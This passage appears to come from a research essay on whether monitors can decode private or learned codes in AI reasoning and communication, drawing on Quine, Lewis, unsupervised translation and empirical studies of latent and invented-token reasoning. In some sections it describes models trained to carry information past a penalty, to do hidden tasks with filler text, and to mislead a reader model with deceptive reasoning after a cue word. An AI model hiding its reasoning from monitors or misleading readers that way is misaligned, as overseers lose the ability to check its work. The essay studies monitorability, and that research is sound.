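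| Code | Information about the attack | Information about what the reader does |
|---|---|---|
| Both riders see one lantern for land and two for sea | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Whoever should guard the bridge sees one lantern, the other two | 0 bits | 1 bit |

In the first row, the lanterns work as reports, and each rider has to know his own part. In the second, they work as orders, and neither rider learns which attack is coming.

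A system that writes to itself may be the only reader of its messages, but it can read them in different situations. In Chen's game, the receiver also sees a third feature of the state, which the sender can't see. Some messages determine the receiver's act regardless of that feature, while others have to be combined with it. A monitor who can see everything the reader sees could check for this difference. If a signal leads to the same act whatever else the reader knows, it works like an order, and if the act varies with the reader's other information, it works like a report. The test fails when the reader has no other relevant information. Chen also concedes that the symbol distinguishing orders from reports could be read as another report about the state.

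### Quine's argument that nothing decides

All of these difficulties concern what a monitor can find out. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued for something stronger, that there is often no correct translation to find. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes two arguments. In the better-known one, a translator meets a speaker of an unknown language, who says "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The translator writes down "rabbit". But whenever a rabbit is there, so is an undetached part of a rabbit, and "gavagai" could refer to that. Pointing at the ear and then the foot and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one doesn't help, because the words translated as "is the same as" could mean "is part of the same rabbit as". The argument runs:

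1. Only facts about what speakers are disposed to say and accept, in circumstances anyone can observe, could make a translation correct.
2. Those facts fit several conflicting translations of a word.
3. If the physical facts don't decide between translations, nothing does.
4. So there is no fact about which translation is correct.

Quine's other argument concerns whole sentences:

1. Translators can match sentences such as "it's raining" by checking when speakers accept them.
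2. Two different theories of the world can agree on every sentence of that kind.
3. So translators who agree on all the matches can still attribute different theories to the speaker, and no further fact shows which of them is right.

Noam Chomsky objected that evidence in science never singles out one theory either, and nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about trees. Quine replied that adopting a theory of nature settles the facts about trees but still leaves the choice between translations open. Robert Kirk objected that the second argument either relies on the first or fails to establish its conclusion.

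Little of this carries over to a finite code with known payoffs. An officer who sees only lanterns can't tell the mirror-image codes apart, but they differ in when the sexton hangs one lantern. That difference is a physical fact, so the codes aren't an example of Quine's indeterminacy. The rabbit argument does apply to how the monitor describes a state. One lantern could mean "soldiers on the road" or "soldiers' boots on the road". If the two always occur together, both descriptions predict the same lanterns and the same defenses, so a monitor interested in what the system will do can use either.

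The indeterminacy affects the parts of messages more than whole messages. The encyclopedia gives an example from Donald Davidson, Quine's student. "Rome is a city in Italy" remains true if "Rome" refers to the area 100 miles south of Rome and "is a city in Italy" applies to areas 100 miles south of Italian cities, because the two odd readings cancel out. Similarly, two monitors could assign different meanings to the halves of a message in Chen's game, combine them by different rules, and still agree on what every complete message means.

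Quine's second argument depends on sentences that are only loosely tied to observation, and the lantern game has none. Notes about hidden intermediate results are closer to being such sentences. But someone who can inspect a network's internals has evidence beyond its outward behavior, and under Quine's first premise that additional evidence is irrelevant.

### Lewis's reply

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, grants the interpreter far more. The interpreter knows every physical fact about a man named Karl, including his history and what he would do in other circumstances, and has to derive what Karl believes, wants and means. Lewis proposes six constraints:

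- *Charity*: Karl believes and wants what he ought to, allowing for his evidence and upbringing.
- *Rationalization*: his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.
- *Truthfulness*: he tries to speak truly in his language and expects others to do the same.
- *Generativity*: the meanings of his sentences follow from a finite and preferably simple set of rules.
- *Manifestation*: his beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say.
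- *Triangle*: his beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

Lewis prefers to work out Karl's beliefs and desires first, from his behavior and his evidence, and to turn to his language afterward. His case against the worst kind of indeterminacy can be put like this:

1. Our common-sense theory of people defines belief, desire and meaning, so Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings are whatever fits that theory well enough.
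2. The physical facts determine what fits, to the extent that anything does.
3. If two interpretations fitted every constraint perfectly and still disagreed about Karl's beliefs, his desires or the truth conditions of his sentences, we would have overlooked a constraint.
4. So we shouldn't expect that kind of disagreement to survive a complete list.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which Lewis offers as a "credo" rather than a proof. A follower of Quine could ask why the missing constraint has to exist. Lewis also concedes that the meanings of whole sentences don't settle the meanings of their parts, and that when no interpretation fits perfectly, different compromises may be equally good.

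The list is more useful to the monitor. Rationalization let the officer exclude the misread codes, because if Revere wants to stop the British and knows the code, he won't prepare the wrong defense every night. When the payoffs are known and the system is well trained, this constraint rules out many wrong readings. Generativity is a riskier guide because it would lead a monitor to expect each part of a message to have its own simple meaning, which isn't true of most of Chen's perfect codes. Charity is also doubtful for a network that may not categorize the world as people do.

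Lewis says he isn't asking how anyone could discover these facts in practice. His interpreter already knows everything physical, whereas a monitor has only a limited record. Two interpretations may fit that record even if only one fits all the facts.

In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis adds that we should interpret a kind of creature, not a single individual. He uses the example of a mass-produced calculator in which a certain internal state stores a certain number. The state means the same in a defective calculator, even if it no longer does its usual job there. This advice could mislead someone who studies learned codes, because separate training runs of the same network can attach opposite meanings to the same signal. Lewis leaves room for that by allowing that people might differ so much inside that Karl's kind contains only Karl. He also suggests that if several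 interpretations of a kind tie for best, we can keep what they agree on. A monitor with two dictionaries that fit equally well can likewise keep the entries they share.

### Translating without a parallel text

The officer can also use what he knows about which messages are likely. Suppose nine attacks in ten come by sea, and in ten nights he sees two lanterns nine times and one lantern once. If two lanterns mean sea, the probability of those ten attacks is 0.9⁹ × 0.1. If they mean land, it is 0.1⁹ × 0.9, about 43 million times smaller. He can therefore work out the code without seeing any attack or defense, provided that the lanterns do report the route. If the two routes are equally likely, both readings remain equally plausible however long he watches.

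*A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022) develops this idea for sperm whale calls, for which nobody has a dictionary or translated examples. The translator has a large collection of source texts, a list Θ of candidate translation rules, and a prior that gives every possible translation a probability based on its plausibility. The method picks the rule whose translations are the most plausible overall.

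The theory assumes that the correct rule is on the list, that no rule gives two source texts the same translation, and that the prior gives every correct translation a nonzero probability. It assumes nothing about the grammar of the source language.

A wrong rule survives if its translations are as plausible as the right ones. Goldwasser and colleagues call such rules plausible ambiguities, and their example is a rule that swaps "left" and "right". Other wrong rules eventually produce nonsense. If a rule does so in more than a fraction γ of texts, its chance of getting through m texts without being caught is less than (1 − γ)ᵐ, the same calculation as for a rare signal. To exclude all such rules with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

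m ≥ (1/γ) · ln(|Θ|/δ)

texts, where |Θ| is the number of candidates. Take δ as 5% and γ as 1%. For a code that substitutes one word for another, a vocabulary of 10 words allows 3.6 million dictionaries and requires about 1,800 texts. A vocabulary of 100 words allows about 10¹⁵⁸ dictionaries but requires only about 37,000 texts, because the requirement grows with the logarithm of their number.

### Why a richer language can be easier

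A more complex language may be easier to translate, because it gives a wrong dictionary more chances to fail. Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate this with three simplified Welsh sentences about which animals eat which: *bwytaodd siarc siarc*, *bwytaodd eog bennog* and *bwytaodd siarc eog*. The reader also has four English sentences: sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, sharks eat sharks, and herring eat mysidacea (small shrimp-like animals). *Bwytaodd* is in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". *Siarc* is the only Welsh word that occurs twice in one sentence, and "sharks" is the only English one, so *siarc* should mean "sharks". *Eog* occurs with *siarc*, and salmon are the only other animals paired with sharks in the English, so *eog* should be "salmon", which leaves *bennog* as "herring". With only the last Welsh sentence, the reader couldn't have identified any of the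 animals.

In their mathematical version, each text states a relation between two things, as these sentences do. The source language has r words for things and the target language has n. Each source word takes part in d facts on average, and α measures how well the facts in the two languages agree, with 1 for complete agreement. With high probability, the share of texts that the method mistranslates is at most on the order of

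log n / (α²d) + (1/α) · √(r log n / m).

More texts shrink the second term but not the first. The first term shrinks when each word appears in more facts or when the two languages agree more closely. Each new word adds about log n bits to the dictionary the translator must find, but it also adds d facts that can expose a wrong entry. In simulations with ten target words, translation became more accurate as the source language grew.

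A second model drops the assumption that texts have parts. Instead, a random fraction α of all texts is nonsense in both languages, as "I died 3 times tomorrow" would be. The error is then at most on the order of

ln |Θ| / (α · min(m, |T|)),

where |T| is roughly the number of different texts in the source language. Translation works if the rule is simple compared with the language. If the list contains every possible pairing of texts, ln |Θ| is so large that the bound guarantees nothing.

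### Why the method needs a prior

Without a prior, every renaming would do as well as the right dictionary. A model of ordinary English text isn't a suitable prior on its own, because English text covers topics, such as smartphones, that whales don't talk about. The prior has to cover whatever the source might plausibly be about. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest giving a language model a description of the setting and letting it judge the candidate translations. In their example, a translation that turns "reef" into "ocean basin" seems plausible until the next paragraph mentions sea turtles at the basin, which is improbable because turtles don't live there.

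For a private code in a model's reasoning, the prior would have to cover the intermediate results that a system might plausibly write down, and people may have no words for some of these. Sonar poses a similar problem for the whale theory, since even an ideal translator might have to write "(something about echolocation)". Learned codes can also break the other assumptions. If a code uses one signal for several states, that signal has no single correct translation, and if a signal's meaning changes with context, the list of rules may not include it. Even when all the assumptions hold, the bounds show only that there is enough information to find the right rule, and the search may take too much computation.

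Goldwasser and colleagues also point out that two beings could talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural. A monitor is in a similar position when a language model's words have changed their meaning, because the ordinary dictionary is one of the possible translations and already turns the reasoning into plausible English. With enough captions, a monitor could probably detect that the translation network wrote "punk" for "child", because "punk" would keep appearing in descriptions of cradles and playgrounds. But more examples would not reveal the private meaning that the speaker gave to "Mike has a hat".

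## How well have learned codes been tested and decoded in practice?

Before a monitor tries to decode a system's signals, it should check that the system uses them, because the system may instead be getting the information directly from what the signals describe.

### Signals that vary and signals that matter

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguish two easily confused properties. *Positive signaling* means that a sender's messages vary with what it sees or does, and *positive listening* means that a different message would change what the receiver does. Only one of the measures they found in use at the time was designed to detect positive listening.

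In their experiment, two networks played a game in which they could exchange messages before each chose an action. The payoffs changed every round, both networks saw all of them, and their interests partly overlapped. After training, a network's message helped to predict its own next action, as if the network were announcing its plans. Lowe and colleagues then repeated the training but replaced every message with a random one before delivery, so that nothing a network sent could affect its partner. The table shows how much the original message revealed about its sender's next action, where zero means it revealed nothing.

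| Training | 2 acts | 4 acts | 8 acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Random messages delivered instead | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Message output left untrained | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Separate networks for acts and messages | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The messages predicted the sender's act just as well when nobody received them. Acts and messages came from the same inner layers, which had learned to sort situations by the best act, so even an untrained output attached to those layers tended to produce different messages for different acts. When the partner did receive the messages, changing one had almost no effect on the partner's choice in 89% of games with two acts and 99.9% of games with eight. The partner had little to gain from using the messages, because the payoffs alone predicted the sender's act about as well.

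A language model also produces its reasoning text and its answer with the same weights. The text could therefore predict the answer because both reflect the same internal activity, even if the model would have given the same answer without the text.

Success at a task doesn't always show that players are communicating. In Lewis's game, the receiver knows nothing except the signal, so players who reliably beat chance must be sending informative signals and using them. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) contrasts games like this with more complex tasks in which communication is only one source of help. In those tasks, players can succeed without communicating.

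Comparing players with and without a channel is more informative. Lowe and colleagues accept that if adding a channel raises the reward, the players must be using it in some way. But they warn against testing trained players by taking the channel away. Networks often fail on unfamiliar input such as an empty channel, so the players may do worse even if the messages carried no information.

In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) trained a language model to reason about two mathematics questions in turn. They based its reward on the second answer and penalized it if its reasoning about the first question contained anything relevant to the second. The model answered the second question correctly 96.5% of the time. Deleting the first piece of reasoning lowered this to 94.4%, but replacing it with a single random token restored the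 original accuracy, so the model needed something in that position but nothing specific.

A better test replaces a message with another ordinary message and keeps everything else the same. Capone did this by swapping messages between examples, and Sullivan and Koller did it by giving models reasoning about a different question. Lowe and colleagues propose measuring the effect separately in each situation. If the best response to a signal varies with the payoffs, the effects may cancel out across situations, so that overall the receiver chooses every act equally often after every signal. A table that pools all the situations would then show no effect, even though the receiver responds to the signals.

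### Reasoning in invented tokens

In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) trained language models to reason in a vocabulary of 64 new tokens that had no meaning at the start. The models could write at most 128 tokens from this vocabulary before answering.

In the first round, randomly chosen tokens sat between a written solution and its answer. The model had access to the solution while processing the tokens, but only to the question and the tokens while producing the answer. Anything useful in the solution therefore had to pass through the tokens' positions. In later rounds the model chose the tokens itself, at first with the solution available and then from the question alone. Finally, reward training favored token sequences that led to answers another AI model judged to be good.

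One of the models, Qwen3-8B, solved about 91% of 500 mathematics problems with an average of 144 tokens per problem, including the answer. A version trained to reason in words solved about 93% with an average of 1,671 tokens.

Ramji and colleagues then shuffled either the invented tokens or the lines of the written reasoning. In a separate test, they cut the reasoning off after 32 tokens.

| Reasoning | Untouched | Shuffled | Cut to 32 tokens |
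|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 92.6% | 81.6% | 80.8% |
| Invented tokens, before reward training | 87.4% | 83.2% | 83.8% |
| Invented tokens, after reward training | 90.6% | 82.8% | 84.6% |

Shuffling the tokens lowered accuracy more after reward training than before it. Ramji and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had learned to combine tokens into meaningful sequences. The model does seem sensitive to their order, but a shuffled sequence is also unfamiliar input, so some of the loss may have nothing to do with meaning. A version of Qwen3-8B trained only on questions and answers solved 85.8% of the problems, more than the model with shuffled tokens, so scrambled reasoning may have been worse than none. A fairer test would give the model an intact sequence that it had written for a different question.

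Varying the vocabulary size gives better evidence that the choice of token matters, because sequences made from a single token can differ only in length. Scores on a test that requires combining facts from several documents rose steadily as Ramji and colleagues increased the vocabulary from one token to 64, then declined with larger vocabularies.

None of this shows what any particular token means. The visible tokens may not even contain the whole message, because during the early training the written solution influenced the answer through the model's internal activity at the tokens' positions. That activity could carry different information for two identical sequences.

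### Text that gives a model room to compute

Cutting off a model's reasoning removes computation as well as symbols, because a model does additional processing for every token in its context. Baherwani and colleagues tested whether this processing helps when the tokens carry no information about the particular question. They inserted the same filler after every question, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, and then required an immediate answer. The prompt also included ten solved examples with the same filler.

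The table shows accuracy before and after adding the numbers for five of the thirteen models.

| Model | Multi-step arithmetic | Four-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% → 14.1% | 77.0% → 82.7% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |

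Filler helped some models a good deal and others not at all. The choice of filler also mattered. When Qwen3-235B counted the variables in a piece of code, a list of animal names helped it more than a list of Fibonacci numbers, although neither is related to code.

These results make both earlier tests harder to interpret. Adding text can raise a model's success even if the text carries no message, so a gain from reasoning doesn't prove that the reasoning is informative. Replacing one text with another can also change the outcome because one helps the model compute more than the other does, even if both carry the same message.

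The role of the filler seems to vary between tasks. In the code task, a simple classifier could predict the correct answer from Qwen's internal activity at the filler positions, and it was more accurate with animal names than with Fibonacci numbers or no filler. This suggests that the model was working on the problem at those positions, although the answer may not have depended on that work. On multiplication without solved examples, however, filler still helped when Baherwani and colleagues prevented the filler positions from drawing on the question. The filler there can't have held any work on the question, but it may have helped by changing how the model distributed its attention.

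Filler can also help a model do a second task that isn't visible in the text. Baherwani and colleagues told Opus 4.5 to answer "N/A" whenever the product of two numbers was odd. It followed this rule in 33.5% of the relevant cases without filler and 44.5% with it, and it multiplied as accurately as before in the remaining cases. Filler showed no clear benefit for two more complicated rules. Someone who read only the filler, the numbers from 1 to 100, couldn't tell that the model was checking for odd products, although the model was following instructions rather than concealing a goal of its own.

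Extra computation probably doesn't explain why Ramji and colleagues' invented tokens worked. When they gave Qwen3-8B identical pause tokens instead, it solved 78.6% of the mathematics problems, compared with 82.4% for the original model.

### Matching messages by the beliefs they produce

If tampering shows that a system uses its signals, the monitor still has to find out what they mean. Andreas, Dragan and Klein tried this in *Translating Neuralese* (2017), where each message was a list of 64 numbers. In one of their games, two cars that can't see each other have to reach their goals without colliding. Pairs of networks learned to coordinate by exchanging these messages, and pairs of people played the same game in English.

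Andreas and colleagues treated a person's message and a network's message as equivalent if they would lead a listener to the same beliefs about the sender's situation. Nobody had examples of the same message in both languages, and it would be risky to match whatever a person and a network said in the same situation, since one might report a position while the other announced a turn.

Let β(z, x) be the probabilities that a listener who sees x and receives message z should assign to the sender's possible situations. The mismatch between a message z and a proposed translation z′ is

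q(z, z′) = E[KL(β(z, x) ‖ β(z′, x))],

where the average covers the contexts in which the messages are likely to occur. The method picks the translation with the smallest mismatch. Andreas and colleagues proved that if the mismatch is at most D, a listener who acts rationally on the translation loses at most √(2D) in expected reward, on a scale where rewards run from 0 to 1.

Matching messages by the actions they produce would work less well for a monitor. In an example from the paper, one language has a name for every shape, and another has only a word for shapes with few sides and a word for shapes with many. The listener has to pull a lever according to the shape's *size*. "Hexagon" is closest in meaning to "many", but "few" happens to make the listener pull the right lever. A translator designed only to produce the right action would choose "few" and give the listener a false belief about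 the shape.

Andreas and colleagues tested their translations of the driving messages by giving a listener a message and two situations and asking which situation the sender had been in. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Sender's language | Listener's language | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Network's | Network's | 85% |
| English | English | 77% |
| English | Network's, after translation | 61% |
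| Network's | English, after translation | 57% |

The translations into English were only slightly better than guessing. The English listener was a computer model that agreed with real people 77% of the time, so these figures only estimate what a person would understand. Networks that drove using translated human messages completed 67% of the trips, compared with 64% when the translations were random. The method did better on simpler games about colors and birds, and translated color messages worked slightly better than people's own descriptions.

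This decoder had far more information than an ordinary monitor would. It could calculate how likely the network was to send each message in any situation, and it had transcripts of people playing the same game.

### Translating without examples or situations

*Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* gave its translator less information. One network described photographs to another in messages of six symbols from a set of 64. The translator received the messages and English captions from the same photo collection, but not the photographs or any indication of which caption went with which message. The captions served as the kind of prior that Goldwasser and colleagues' theory requires, since they showed what the messages were likely to be about.

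The translations had BLEU scores of 6.1 to 9.2 against human captions, depending on the game. Messages from untrained networks scored 0.07. The same method scored 5.65 when translating Chinese captions, though it had fewer captions to learn from.

Captions of different photographs often share phrases, so a fluent caption for the wrong picture can also earn some credit on this score. A second score measures how well a text fits the actual photograph. The best set of translations averaged 0.19, compared with 0.15 for the untrained networks and 0.29 for real captions. The translations often captured the main object but missed details, and some added things that weren't in the picture, such as a computer mouse.

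The easiest code to translate came from the game in which each wrong photograph was from a different category. This fits the earlier finding that such wrong photographs encourage codes for categories, which English captions also tend to mention.

The researchers also compared codes from separate runs of the same game. When a photograph's message translated well in one run, its message in another run was no more likely to translate well. They conclude that each run produced its own code. A monitor would therefore have to train a new translator for every run, and could learn little from its success with one code about which messages to trust in the next.

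### Recovering the steps of a calculation

Some models reason without writing any symbols. A language model normally turns its internal state into a token, which becomes input for the next step. A latent reasoning model skips the token and feeds the internal state back in directly, as a "latent token".

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, studied two designs, Coconut and CODI, in small models that used six latent tokens per question. They first checked whether the models needed these tokens. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models nearly always gave the same answer without them, so there was little point in decoding them. They concentrated on school arithmetic, where the answers did depend on the latent tokens.

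For each latent token, the researchers listed the ten ordinary tokens the model would have been most likely to write at that point. Then they searched the lists for the steps of a known solution. One problem asks how long Carmen spent on three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The numbers 30, 40 and 70 appeared in the lists in that order, matching the minutes for the crosswords, the sudokus and the total.

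This search found a complete known solution behind 65% to 93% of correct answers, depending on the model. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for any of five solutions taken from other problems, they found one only 2% to 8% of the time. The 65% to 93% rates come from a search that could take numbers from the question as well as from the latent tokens. When it could use only the latent tokens, the rate fell to between 8% and 17% in three of the four models, which kept the results of their calculations but rarely the numbers that went into them.

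A second method, which doesn't require a known solution, proposes calculations that would produce the decoded numbers, then changes a number in the question and checks whether the decoded result changes accordingly. If a proposed step is 10 × 3 = 30, for example, changing the 10 to 11 should change the 30 to 33. The researchers ran three such checks on each step. In the model easiest to decode, they verified a whole solution for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass at least one check, and for 67% when each step had to pass all three. They succeeded much less often when the model's answer was wrong, so failure to find a solution is a sign that the answer may be wrong.

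Changing the question shows that a latent token varies with a particular step of the calculation. In Lowe and colleagues' terms, this is evidence of signaling but not of listening. Dilgren and Wiegreffe don't claim that the model uses the steps they decoded.

The decoder also had an advantage with these models. They had learned to reason from written solutions, and the decoder read their internal states through the vocabulary they used to write ordinary numbers. Dilgren and Wiegreffe caution that the same methods may fail on models whose latent reasoning is less closely tied to written language. Ramji and colleagues' models also learned from written solutions, but their visible tokens began as random choices, so no existing dictionary connects those tokens to numbers or words.

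### Why outsiders can follow private nicknames

People who share a language are much better at understanding one another's private conventions. *Idiosyncratic but not opaque* (Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues, 2025) used transcripts of games in which groups of people described the same twelve abstract figures to each other over six rounds. Outsiders who read the messages from a single turn picked the right figure 62% of the time, compared with 8.3% by chance.

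That average covers the first and last rounds, and groups of six as well as pairs, so it isn't a score for finished nicknames alone. Messages from the last round were probably a little harder to understand, but how easily outsiders recognized a figure depended more on the figure than on the round. The outsiders also learned after each choice whether they had been right. This feedback, which a monitor often doesn't get, may have helped them with later messages.

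Boyce and colleagues also picked ten games in which the players had developed especially short and unusual names. Outsiders who read a whole game in its original order did better than those who read the same messages in random order, and the original players did better still. Seeing how a name developed evidently helps outsiders, but it doesn't fully replace having taken part.

Nicknames like "martini" stay readable because they usually keep a word from a longer description, and an outsider who knows the word can often see the resemblance too. Boyce and colleagues found that descriptions were easier to understand if they resembled what other groups had said, and harder if they were more unusual. They also cite a 1987 experiment by Herbert Clark and Edward Schaefer in which pairs tried to hide their meaning from eavesdroppers, who could often work it out.

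Knowing English doesn't help an outsider decode a code built from nothing. If the players had used twelve arbitrary symbols instead of English, an outsider would have done no better than chance (8.3%). An outsider could still learn the code from examples with correct answers, as Capone's new listeners partly did.

A language model's chain of thought starts out more like the nicknames, which is one reason others could often follow Sullivan and Koller's small models. But six rounds of conversation are a weak test of what long training might do to a vocabulary. The players also wanted their partners to understand them immediately, and nobody paid them to mislead outsiders.

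Baherwani and colleagues rewarded a model for misleading others. Its reward was higher when it answered correctly and a model without that training, reading the same reasoning, did not. It learned to state the right answer early, write a word such as "wait" or "however", and continue with bad reasoning that led to a wrong answer. The other model followed the reasoning to the wrong answer. The trained model used the word as a cue to go back to its first answer, which is almost the opposite of what a reader would expect.

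### What a model's internals add

When a model writes "scoreboard", its internal activity might show whether the word refers to a game or to the system grading the model, even if the text doesn't.

Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, found differences of this general kind in models solving mathematics problems. They had GPT-5 label passages of reasoning by function, such as recalling a formula, drawing a deduction or doing arithmetic, and then looked at words that were common in two kinds of passage. In Qwen3-8B's early layers, the internal representations of such a word from the two kinds of passage were mixed together. In the middle and later layers they mostly separated by kind of passage, although they mixed again somewhat in the last layer.

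The researchers also trained classifiers to identify the function of a passage. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a classifier that used Qwen's internal activity scored 0.94, and the best one that used only the passage's words scored 0.85. GPT-5 had assigned the labels by reading the text, so the gap doesn't mean that the internal activity revealed something hidden from readers. The word-based classifiers ignored word order, so they had much less information than a person reading the passage would.

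A monitor could use the same approach to compare a word's representations in different contexts, or before and after reward training. But the representations of ordinary words also vary with context, so a difference wouldn't prove that a word had acquired a private meaning. The monitor would still need an independent way to tell what each use referred to.

Translating internal activity directly into English could provide that, but Denamganaï's test suggests that training may do little to make individual claims in the translation accurate. Translations may reliably show that a model is thinking about scores but still be wrong about whose scores they are.
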